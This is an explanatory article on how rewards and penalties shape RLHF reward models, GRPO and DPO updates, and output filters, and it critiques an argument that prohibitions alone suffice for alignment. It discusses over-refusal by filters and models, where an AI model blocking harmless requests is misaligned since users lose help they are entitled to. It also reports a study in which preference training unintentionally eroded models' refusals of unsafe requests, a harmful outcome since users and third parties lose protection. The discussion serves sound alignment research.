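# Penalties and Rewards in Reward Models and Output Filters

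## What counts as a positive or a negative signal

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities, and draws the next token from them. After initial training on web text, the model can continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer helpfully or avoid harm. Developers give it those tendencies by training it further on judgements of its responses. Many also run an output filter, a separate classifier that scores a response and blocks it when the score crosses a threshold.

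Both steps depend on telling good outputs from bad ones, using positive or negative signals. A positive signal is a score, a label or a term in the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) that makes an output more likely or marks it as acceptable. A negative signal makes an output less likely or marks it as unacceptable. It is hard to compare how well the two work because a negative number isn't always a negative signal. A score of −1 can make a response less likely, leave its likelihood unchanged, or make it more likely, depending on how the training algorithm uses the score.

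### How comparisons become a score

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers then use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a language model whose final layer outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that the raters' choices often mix several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The single number then has to reflect all of them.

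The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, connects the choices to the numbers. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Under the formula, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice. If one response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13 when the rater chose it and 2.13 when the rater chose the other. Each comparison pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally, so a pairwise dataset is by construction half positive and half negative.

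Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Scores of 2 and 0, 12 and 10, or −9 and −11 all give an 88% probability that the first response is preferred. Zero therefore has no special meaning on this scale. Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one model, "LOVE" scored about +4.6 and "killers" about −9.3. Adding 10 to every score would make the score for "killers" positive without changing anything the model learned from its raters.

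Some reward models have a meaningful zero. An outcome reward model is trained on single responses labeled 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The same S-shaped function converts its output, a logit, into the probability that the response is correct. A logit of zero means even odds, and adding a constant to the logits would make the predictions wrong. Developers can also use an ordinary language model as an AI judge by prompting it to score or compare responses, without special training.

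### How a score becomes an update

The model in training goes by the name of policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses. It generates responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters. For each response the algorithm computes the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that response more likely, and multiplies this direction by a weight. A positive weight makes the response more likely, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a weight of zero does nothing. (Where the probability goes, or comes from, is a matter for the theory of individual updates.)

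The simplest algorithm, basic REINFORCE, can use the reward itself as the weight, but this is noisy. If all rewards lie between 5 and 6, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the poor ones. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward first. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better the response did than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates the baseline with an additional network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the DeepSeekMath project, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

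Suppose two developers score the same four responses, two good and two bad. One rewards each good response with 1 and gives each bad one 0, while the other gives each good response 0 and penalizes each bad one with −1.

| | Each good response | Each bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scheme: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| after subtracting the mean, 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| after dividing by the standard deviation, 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
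| Penalty scheme: 0, 0, −1, −1 | 0 | −1 |
| after subtracting the mean, −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| after dividing by the standard deviation, 0.5 | +1 | −1 |

The two developers are running the same training. *Shop-R1* (2025), a project that trains models to imitate online shoppers, includes a general proof that GRPO's advantages stay the same when the same constant is added to every reward in a group, or when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number.

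Without a baseline, the weights are the raw scores, so the first developer updates the model only on its good responses (positive-only training) and the second only on its bad responses (negative-only training). If training is on-policy, meaning it uses responses the current model has just produced, both schemes still move the model in the same direction on average, though their noise from batch to batch differs. They agree on average because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one, so adding the same amount to every response's weight doesn't change the average update.

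Off-policy training, which uses responses from another source or from an earlier version of the model, loses that protection. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), the baseline then does more than reduce noise. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a resulting trade-off, in which a baseline low enough that no reward falls below zero once it is subtracted makes off-policy training stable but effectively removes the negative signal.

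Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the end point of training unchanged. RLHF usually limits how far the policy may drift from its starting model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives a formula for the best policy under that limit. Each response's probability is its starting probability times e^(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the response's reward and τ sets the strength of the limit. Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies every term by e^(c/τ), and the rescaling cancels that factor.

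### Where relative scoring misleads

Subtracting a group mean can turn a negative reward into a positive training signal. *CoRPO* (2025) explains that GRPO measures a response against the others sampled with it, not against absolute correctness. If four harmful responses receive −1, −3, −3 and −3, the mean is −2.5, so the mildest response gets an advantage of +1.5 and training makes it more likely. If all four receive −1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups because their rewards don't differ.

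A harsher penalty for failure can also unintentionally reward partial success. With two levels of reward, any two numbers give the same advantages as long as the good response gets the higher one. With three levels, the choice of numbers matters. If one full success scores 1, one partial success scores 0.5 and one failure scores 0, the partial success is at the mean and receives no update. Lowering the failure's score to −1 reduces the mean to about 0.17, which gives the partial success a positive advantage.

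GRPO also balances the two signals automatically. For rewards of 1 and 0, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives an advantage of √((1−p)/p) for a correct response and −√(p/(1−p)) for an incorrect one, where p is the share of correct responses in the group. If one response in four is correct, it gets +1.73 and each of the other three gets −0.58. If three in four are correct, the one incorrect response gets −1.73. The rarer outcome has the larger weight per response, and the positive and negative totals are always equal in size.

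### How a score becomes a block

A filter needs only one score per response and one threshold. Some filters score harmfulness and block responses above the threshold, while others score acceptability and block those below it. Multiplying all scores and the threshold by −1 turns one design into the other without changing any decisions.

A filter's recall is the share of harmful responses it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless responses it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a filter flags 45 of those along with 19 of the 950 harmless ones. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%, but about 30% of the responses it flags are harmless. A stricter threshold can raise both rates but cannot lower either. False positives lead to over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests.

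Adding a constant to a reward model's scores can change which responses a filter with a fixed threshold blocks. In RLHF, raters compare responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) states that rewards under different prompts need not share a common scale. If two responses to one prompt score 3 and 1, and two responses to another score 0 and −2, a filter that blocks everything below 0.5 blocks both responses to the second prompt. If training had placed that prompt's scores 2 points higher, one of them would have passed, and the training loss would have been identical.

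Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much the share of responses kept by a fixed threshold changes between datasets. For each of six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of a dataset of rated answers. The same thresholds kept 26 to 35% of the other half, but on a second dataset, five of the six models kept 46 to 60%. The task was selecting helpful answers for training data, so the figures do not directly measure the filtering of harmful content, but a safety filter built on such a model would face the same problem whenever the mix of prompts changed.

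### Five places where the sign matters

The sign of a raw score often has no effect on the result, so anyone comparing penalties and rewards has to specify where in the process they differ. There are five possible places.

1. The question put to raters. For two responses, "which is better?" and "which is worse?" ask for the same information. For four responses they don't. Picking the best yields three comparisons that all involve the best response, and picking the worst yields three that all involve the worst, so the reward model gets its detail at different ends of the scale. Wording can also change the answers themselves, an effect known as framing.

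2. The weight of each label in the loss. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, set three losses side by side. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, applies one common weight to the good and the bad example of a pair. Unlikelihood training and a method by the name of ExMATE have a separate coefficient on the bad example, and at zero they reduce to plain imitation of good ones. In reinforcement learning, the Weighted-REINFORCE objective that *AGPO* (2026) writes out gives correct responses +λ and incorrect ones −1. Put those same two rewards through GRPO and λ vanishes in the standardising.

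3. The direction of the update after the baseline. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, define negative learning by this effect: it is whatever part of the objective lowers the likelihood of selected outputs. With rewards of 1 and 0 the baseline works as a dial. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) notes that lowering it emphasises successes and raising it strengthens the suppression of failures. At 0 the training is positive-only, and at 1 it is negative-only. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the weights in between: for a baseline of p + δ, a success counts 1 − p − δ and a failure −(p + δ). With half the responses correct and δ at 0.1, that is +0.4 against −0.6.

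4. The wording of a rule. A developer can instruct an AI judge to favour honest responses or to mark down dishonest ones. Real instructions tend to do both. A widely copied judging prompt, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints, asks for attention to helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and then forbids the judge to let length or the order of the answers influence it.

5. The threshold of a filter. A filter can let through only what scores as clearly acceptable, or block only what scores as clearly harmful. The two policies treat the doubtful middle in opposite ways.

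### Training a model and catching a bad output

The five places belong to two different questions. One is which signal trains a better model. Evidence on this comes from how often the trained policy's responses are correct, harmful, or needless refusals. For problems with checkable answers, a common measure is Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem has a Pass@1 of 10% and a Pass@10 of about 65%, while a model that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never the others scores 10% on both. Pass@k at large k therefore reflects a variety of approaches that a single attempt would miss.

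The other question is which signal detects bad outputs better, as measured by recall and false positive rate on existing responses. An answer to one question may not hold for the other. GRPO cancels any shift that applies to all responses to a prompt, so a reward model whose scores are badly misaligned across prompts can still train a policy well but make a poor filter. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a mild case of this in otherwise matched reward models with 1.7 billion parameters. The version that learned only the differences within each prompt ranked 76.1% of response pairs correctly, against 75.3% for the version that also learned each prompt's average rating. But when each picked the best 30% of responses across all prompts, the first version chose a set that human raters had scored 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

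## Theory: how a penalty and a reward change a model's probabilities

Suppose a model has just sampled token y. Let π_v be the probability it gave to each token v in its vocabulary, and z_v the corresponding logit. The softmax function sets π_v to e^(z_v) divided by the sum of e^z over the vocabulary. Raising one token's logit therefore lowers the probability of every other token, and lowering that logit raises them. Penalties and rewards differ mainly in which tokens lose probability and which gain it.

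### The update for a single token

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, start from a simple loss, −R × π_y, where R is +1 if the response was correct and −1 if it was wrong. Differentiating the softmax shows that π_y rises with its own logit at the rate π_y(1 − π_y), and falls with the logit of any other token v at the rate π_y × π_v. With step size η, one update does the following:

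Reward: z_y rises by η × π_y(1 − π_y), and every other z_v falls by η × π_y × π_v.

Penalty: z_y falls by η × π_y(1 − π_y), and every other z_v rises by η × π_y × π_v.

The two updates are equal in size and opposite in direction, so any asymmetry between them must come from which tokens receive them, how often, and when they stop.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the formulas with a word problem in which the token "6" is wrong, while "7" and "2" can both lead to the correct answer. Suppose "6", "7" and "2" have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and η is 1. Penalising "6" changes their logits by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, respectively. Rewarding "7" changes them by −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03.

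| Token | Before | After penalising "6" | After rewarding "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" (wrong) | 0.600 | 0.504 | 0.518 |
| "7" | 0.300 | 0.383 | 0.382 |
| "2" | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

"7" gains almost the same amount either way, but "2" gains 13% under the penalty and nothing under the reward. The reward lowers the logit of "2" slightly, but it lowers the logit of "6" by more, so the probability of "2" holds steady. The penalty shares the freed probability between both good continuations, while the reward gives it to the one the model happened to sample.

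### Why repeated rewards narrow the distribution

Now suppose training has eliminated "6", leaving "7" at 0.75 and "2" at 0.25. Both are correct, so every sample earns a reward. Under the loss above, a reward for either token raises its logit by 0.1875 and lowers the other's by the same amount. But the model samples "7" three times as often. A batch with three samples of "7" and one of "2" widens the gap between their logits by 0.75, which raises the probability of "7" from 75% to 86%. Negative-only training would not have changed either probability, because the batch contained no errors. Zhu and colleagues count the fact that updates stop when there are no errors among the main advantages of penalties.

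The loss they trained with differs slightly from the one they analysed. Like PPO and GRPO, it uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) write out the gradient of this ratio in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, and it is a gradient of the log-probability. The factor π_y therefore disappears, so a penalty lowers the sampled token's logit by 1 − π_y and raises the others by π_v, and a reward does the reverse. Rare tokens get much larger updates than under the analysed loss. In the example with 75% and 25%, one reward for "2" has as much effect as three for "7", but "7" is sampled three times as often, so on average neither gains on the other.

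The average update is also the same for both signs. With the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the log-probability rewards for "7" and "2", weighted by how often the model samples each token, add up to logit changes of −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. The log-probability penalties on "6", weighted the same way, add up to the same changes. This is the equivalence of on-policy schemes from the previous section, so average updates alone can't explain why positive-only training loses variety faster.

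Chance can eliminate an answer that would be rewarded. If the model happens not to sample "2" for a while, every reward for "7" lowers the probability of "2". Once that probability is close to zero, the model no longer samples "2", so no reward can raise it again. Rewards keep causing this random drift after the model has stopped making mistakes, but penalties don't, because there is nothing left to penalize.

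While errors remain, "7" also gains more than "2" on average. Peng and colleagues observe that the expected reinforcement of each candidate is proportional to its current probability. They tracked the probabilities of the top-ranked tokens while training two models, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on maths problems. Under GRPO, each model increasingly sampled its top-ranked token. Positive-only training strengthened this trend, while negative-only training slowed it but did not stop it.

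### How a penalty can squeeze out good answers

Penalties narrow the distribution even though they raise the logit of every other token, because they raise those logits in proportion to the tokens' current probabilities. Zhu and colleagues consider this a strength because the model's existing knowledge guides where the probability goes. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same proportionality but calls it a "rich-get-richer" dynamic, in which less likely but valid lines of reasoning receive almost none of the probability.

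Both readings can be right, depending on which token takes the penalty. Let S be the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which is close to 1 when one token dominates and close to 0 when the probability is spread thinly. For a small step, the softmax formula implies that an unpenalised token gains probability only if

π_v > S − π_y

If the penalty falls on the model's top choice, S can't be larger than π_y, so every other token gains. This happened with "6", where S was 0.46 and π_y was 0.6. If the penalty falls on an unlikely token while another dominates, the dominant token can be the only one likely enough to gain.

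Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a log-probability penalty falls on the least likely one. For a small step, another token gains probability only if it starts above about 0.81. With a step size of 1, the penalty changes the logits by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. The most likely token rises to 0.956 and the penalised token falls to 0.0016. The second most likely token falls to 0.043, losing more than half its probability even though it was not penalised. If the penalty had fallen on the most likely token instead, that token would have dropped to 0.882, and the other two would have risen to 0.107 and 0.011.

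This matters for Pass@k. Peng and colleagues give the expected number of distinct tokens in K samples as the sum of 1 − (1 − π_v)^K over the vocabulary. Eight samples would contain 1.6 different tokens on average before the penalty on the unlikely token, and 1.3 after it. They propose strengthening a penalty only when the sampled token is the current top choice, and sharing part of each reward among the top few candidates. On a toy problem with three moves and six correct sequences, GRPO ended up producing one of the six almost every time. Adding a bonus for randomness kept the model producing all six but lowered accuracy to 48%, while the modified method kept all six with 100% accuracy.

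The damage from penalising an unlikely token depends on the loss and the source of the data. With the loss that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the extra factor π_y makes the same update a hundred times smaller, and the probabilities barely move, to 0.901, 0.089 and 0.0098. On-policy sampling gives similar protection with a log-probability penalty, because the model samples a 1% token only once in a hundred tries, so the average update is small even though each penalty causes a large one. Off-policy data lacks this protection, because if a fixed dataset contains a bad response, training penalises it on every pass, however unlikely the model already was to produce it.

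Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They proved that, in a simple classifier with a softmax output and fixed input features, a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalised class and raises that of the most probable remaining class. They also describe, as trends, that likely classes tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and that the effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the penalised class is less likely. A language model satisfies the proof's assumptions only loosely, because its features change during training and each token depends on the ones before it. *SPS* (2026) nonetheless describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning when a few tokens already hold most of the probability.

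Ren and Sutherland also looked for the effect in DPO. They used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses from each of two public datasets. They tracked the likelihood of many kinds of response, including the preferred one, the rejected one and paraphrases of both. Nearly all of them became less likely as training went on, and the lost probability moved to the model's most probable tokens. The log-likelihood of the most probable token at each position of the preferred response rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). Ordinary training on preferred responses had raised their log-likelihood only from −130 to −90. The most probable tokens don't necessarily make a good answer together, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes start repeating phrases after preference training.

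Their remedy was to train the model to imitate the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before running DPO, so that the later penalties would fall on text the model found likely. This made the model slightly worse at first, and ChatGPT preferred it to the standard version in only 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred it in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. This is fairly good evidence for the explanation as well as the remedy, because if the total amount of negative training were the only cause of the problem, we would not expect the remedy to help.

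### When the preferred answer loses probability

Squeezing can't explain every case in which DPO makes the preferred answer less likely. When both answers to a prompt are one token long, DPO raises the logit of the preferred token and lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount. The two answers' effects on all other logits cancel, as Ren and Sutherland acknowledge. If every logit could move independently, the preferred token would therefore have to become more likely.

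In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that preferred responses often become less likely on average even as the training loss improves. They call this likelihood displacement. It can happen because the loss measures only the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, and that gap can widen while both log-probabilities fall.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the answer is a single token. They trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and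 "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Some displacement is harmless. When they trained the same model to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to variants such as lowercase "yes".

Logits can't move independently, because a language model computes each one by multiplying the same hidden vector, which represents the text so far, by a vector that belongs to the token. Changing the hidden vector can therefore shift all the logits at once. In a tiny model, the token vectors might be (2, 0) for "No", (2, 2) for "Never" and (−2, −1) for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden vector along the difference between their vectors, (0, −2). The first number cancels out because the two negative words share it. Moving the hidden vector by half that difference leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that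 of "Yes" by 1. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they end at about 0.75, 0.01 and 0.24. The loss has improved because "No" is now 126 times as likely as "Never" instead of 17 times, but the only token whose probability rose is "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, they sum the hidden vectors along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They sorted a preference dataset by this score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred responses lost more likelihood as the score rose, and gained likelihood when the pairs had low scores. The number of characters or words the two responses shared did not predict the outcome.

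This effect can undermine safety training. The same team took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two responses from the model and marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so another model picked the better one. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

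These responses came from the models themselves, so penalising likely text isn't always safe either. Penalising one refusal also makes similar refusals less likely. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an ordinary imitation term for the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. The practical lesson for building a safety dataset is to pair refusals with harmful answers and leave out pairs in which both responses refuse.

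### Why penalties need a limit

The push from a reward fades as a token becomes more likely, while the push from a penalty grows as a token becomes less likely. The usual loss for a good token, −log π_y, reaches its minimum of zero when the token is certain, and the push on the token's logit, 1 − π_y, shrinks to zero as well. Reversing the sign for a bad token gives log π_y, which falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. The push is 0.99 when the token's probability is 0.01, and 0.9999 when it is 0.0001. Training can therefore keep improving this loss indefinitely by suppressing a response that the model would never produce anyway, and each step can also lower the probability of other responses.

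DPO has a built-in damper. Its loss for a preferred response y+ and a rejected one y− is

−log σ(β × [log(π(y+)/π₀(y+)) − log(π(y−)/π₀(y−))])

where π₀ is the starting model, β is a constant and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. This loss can't fall below zero, and the updates shrink as the gap between the two responses grows. They may shrink slowly, however. If β is 0.1, the ratio of good to bad has to improve about 22,000-fold before the weight on the pair drops from 0.5 to 0.27. That is less extreme than it sounds for responses of several hundred tokens, where small changes multiply, but it leaves room for a lot of pushing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that process both images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already unlikely, and argues that the damper often fails to suppress their updates.

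Clipping limits how much a penalty can lower a token's probability in one batch. With the setting of 0.2 that Zhu and colleagues used, the penalty stops acting on a token once its probability has fallen by more than 20% from its value when the batch was sampled. Each new batch measures the fall from the token's current probability, so ten batches that each removed 20% would leave the token with about 11% of its original probability.

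A pull towards the starting model can also limit the end point. Under the formula for the best policy in the previous section, a reward of −1 with τ = 0.5 multiplies a response's probability by e^(−2), or about 0.14, before rescaling, so the response becomes rarer but remains possible. This works for rewards on the model's own samples. If training instead applies a log-probability penalty to a fixed dataset, the usual pull does little to stop a penalised response's probability from collapsing, because the pull is averaged over the policy's own outputs and the response's contribution to that average vanishes along with its probability. Developers often weaken or remove the pull for reasoning tasks, and Zhu and colleagues left it out of both their positive-only and negative-only training because results were better without it.

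The remaining option is a penalty that shrinks as the token becomes less likely. Unlikelihood training replaces log π_y with −log(1 − π_y), which is close to zero for an unlikely token. ExMATE penalises a type of average of the response's token probabilities. For a single token, this is the probability itself, which is the loss that Zhu and colleagues analysed. The table shows how strongly each penalty pushes down the logit of a bad token, with all coefficients set to 1.

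| Penalty term | Token at 0.01 | Token at 0.50 | Token at 0.99 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, log π_y | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | none |
| Probability, π_y | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood, −log(1 − π_y) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0 |

The log-probability penalty pushes hardest on errors the model almost never makes, and unlikelihood pushes hardest on errors it almost always makes. The probability penalty has little effect on either kind. Zhu and colleagues see its small effect on near-certain tokens as an advantage, because a wrong solution contains many of them, such as ordinary grammar, that had nothing to do with the mistake. It is a drawback when the near-certain token is itself the mistake.

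### What happens to the other tokens

Most of these methods reward a good response and penalise a bad one in the same update. Tuan and Wang worked out the combined effect for DPO, unlikelihood and ExMATE at positions where the two responses have different tokens, assuming that the model's predictions in the two contexts are nearly the same. All three methods raise the probability of the good token and lower that of the bad one. They differ in how they affect the rest of the vocabulary and in when they stop.

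DPO mostly moves probability from the bad token to the good one and leaves the other tokens' logits almost unchanged. It stops changing the model once the bad response has almost no probability, even if the good response is still unlikely. Unlikelihood and ExMATE keep changing the model until the good token's probability reaches 1. With unlikelihood, the other tokens' logits rise while the bad token's probability is above 1/(1 + β), where β is now the coefficient on the bad example, and fall once it is below. At β = 1, this threshold is 50%. ExMATE's threshold is 1/β, so at β = 1 the other tokens' logits never rise. Its penalty mainly helps the good response gain probability.

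Tuan and Wang conclude that DPO suits cases where some loss of probability is acceptable and the good response doesn't need to become as likely as possible. They recommend unlikelihood when suppressing the bad response matters nearly as much as promoting the good one and the two share few words. When the good response has priority, they recommend ExMATE. They also found that adding ExMATE to DPO, instead of adding plain imitation, raised its win rate by 18%.

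Their account of shared tokens is less convincing. They calculate that DPO lowers the probability of a token that appears in both responses once the good response is more likely than the bad one. But until two responses to the same prompt diverge, their tokens have identical log-probabilities, so the two halves of DPO's gradient cancel exactly. Any such decline must come from tokens after the responses diverge, where the contexts differ, or from other prompts. Their calculation also misses the squeezing that Ren and Sutherland measured, because it assumes nearly equal contexts, and the reward cancels the penalty's side effects only if both act in similar contexts.

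### When a penalty is enough

A penalty can only redistribute probability among answers the model already has some chance of giving. Suppose two wrong tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.399, and the correct one has 0.001. One log-probability penalty on the first token, with step size 1, cuts its probability to 0.403 and raises the second wrong token's to 0.596. The correct token stays at 0.001. A single reward for the correct token would raise its probability to 0.0045, more than four times its starting value. On-policy training would need about a thousand samples to produce that token once, so in practice the token to reward would have to come from another source, such as a human demonstration or a stronger model.

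The case for penalties is therefore strongest when the model makes the error often, the training data is on-policy, and the starting model already gives correct answers a fair share of the remaining probability. Penalties then remove errors without favouring one correct answer over another because it came up first. With a fixed dataset of errors the model seldom makes, a log-probability penalty mostly reinforces whatever the model already prefers, which helps only if that is right. The developer then needs a bounded penalty or, better, fresh responses from the current model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that GRPO uses fresh responses by design, as its training responses change with every iteration. A model that is weak at the task needs good examples first.

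Zhu and colleagues tested negative-only training under nearly ideal conditions, using on-policy training and Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics. Even so, performance declined noticeably when the training ran for hundreds of steps. The decline did not appear when they kept the rewards at a tenth of their normal weight, which suggests that a small positive signal is enough to keep the penalties from doing damage. They list the narrow choice of models as a limitation.

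## The argument that prohibitions are easier to learn than preferences

The update formulas treat rewards and penalties symmetrically, but Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that the human judgements behind them are asymmetric. In Cheng's view, people can reliably say what is wrong with a response but can't fully specify what would make it better, so developers should concentrate on learning what people reject. Cheng reports no new experiments but offers the argument as an explanation for others' published results, including the finding that negative-only training can match standard methods on maths problems.

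### Premises and conclusion

A rater choosing between two responses weighs several qualities at once, and the right amount of each depends on the others and on who is asking. For example, a concise answer for a beginner needs more detail than one for an expert. Cheng calls such preferences "continuously coupled" and concludes that no finite set of rules or examples can capture them.

Errors supposedly have four properties that preferences lack. They are discrete (a response either contains the error or doesn't), they are independent of one another, a rater can check for them without weighing the whole response, and they are errors in every context. Cheng's examples include malware, self-contradiction, the wrong format and false statements about capital cities.

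The argument is that prohibitions converge on acceptable responses. Each prohibition rules out some responses, and no later one allows them again. After enough prohibitions, any response still permitted is "approximately acceptable", and the model's existing command of language is enough to produce one. Preferences don't accumulate like this, because one user may prefer response A to response B while another prefers B.

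### Checkable does not mean negative

The premises run together two distinctions. One is whether a judgement is positive or negative. The other is whether a rater can make it without weighing everything else. All four combinations exist:

| | Easy to check | Depends on context |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The code passes its tests | The explanation suits a beginner |
| Negative | The code fails its tests | The explanation is patronising |

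Cheng compares preferences that are hard to check with errors that are easy to check. But "passes" and "fails" are two results of the same check, and "patronising" is as hard to define as "suits a beginner". The argument supports using checkable judgements wherever they exist, whether they reward or penalise an output.

Many safety rules also fail the test of stability. Cheng's example of a checkable rule is the yes-or-no question of whether a response contains instructions for making weapons. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith give a case where this rule fails. Claude should tell a user how to whittle a knife, but not a user who wants to kill his sister with it, even though the instructions could be identical.

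They also imagine 1,000 people asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most are probably curious or want to stay safe, so the model can tell them what not to mix and why. It should hesitate more over a request for step-by-step instructions. The decision depends on who is likely to be asking, how bad the harm could be and how useful the answer is to everyone else. Cheng attributes this kind of weighing to preferences. Even a false statement about a capital city is fine in a quiz that asks players to spot the mistake.

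Some prohibitions hold in every context. Askell and Carlsmith list seven "hard constraints", including never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties and never generating child sexual abuse material. But even these involve matters of degree, such as what counts as "serious uplift" to someone building a weapon. Askell and Carlsmith want the constraints to apply only in flagrant cases, with unclear ones left to judgement.

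### What no prohibition removes

By definition, adding prohibitions never enlarges the set of permitted responses, but most of the responses that remain may still be poor. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible replies, of which 890 are harmful, 100 are empty or evasive and 10 are useful. Banning every harmful reply leaves 110, and only 9% of those are useful. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) similarly notes that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless.

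A rule against unhelpful replies would exclude empty replies, but it is a preference worded as a prohibition, because a rater has to know what would have helped in order to apply it. Without such a rule, the outcome depends on the starting model. If that model is more likely to refuse than to give a useful answer, penalising harmful replies does not train it to favour useful answers over refusals.

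Cheng also argues that prohibitions have the advantage of never conflicting with one another. Askell and Carlsmith agree that a model can always obey all of their hard constraints at once, because refusing satisfies every one of them. But this also lets a model comply without ever helping. Once the model also has a duty to help, such as by warning someone about a dangerous gas, that duty can conflict with the prohibitions. They therefore reject the idea that an unhelpful response is automatically safe.

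In a section on limits, Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone are "inherently positive" and may be hard to specify through prohibitions. Cheng proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and preferences for the rest. This division is sensible, but it means giving up the claim that enough prohibitions would make any remaining response acceptable.

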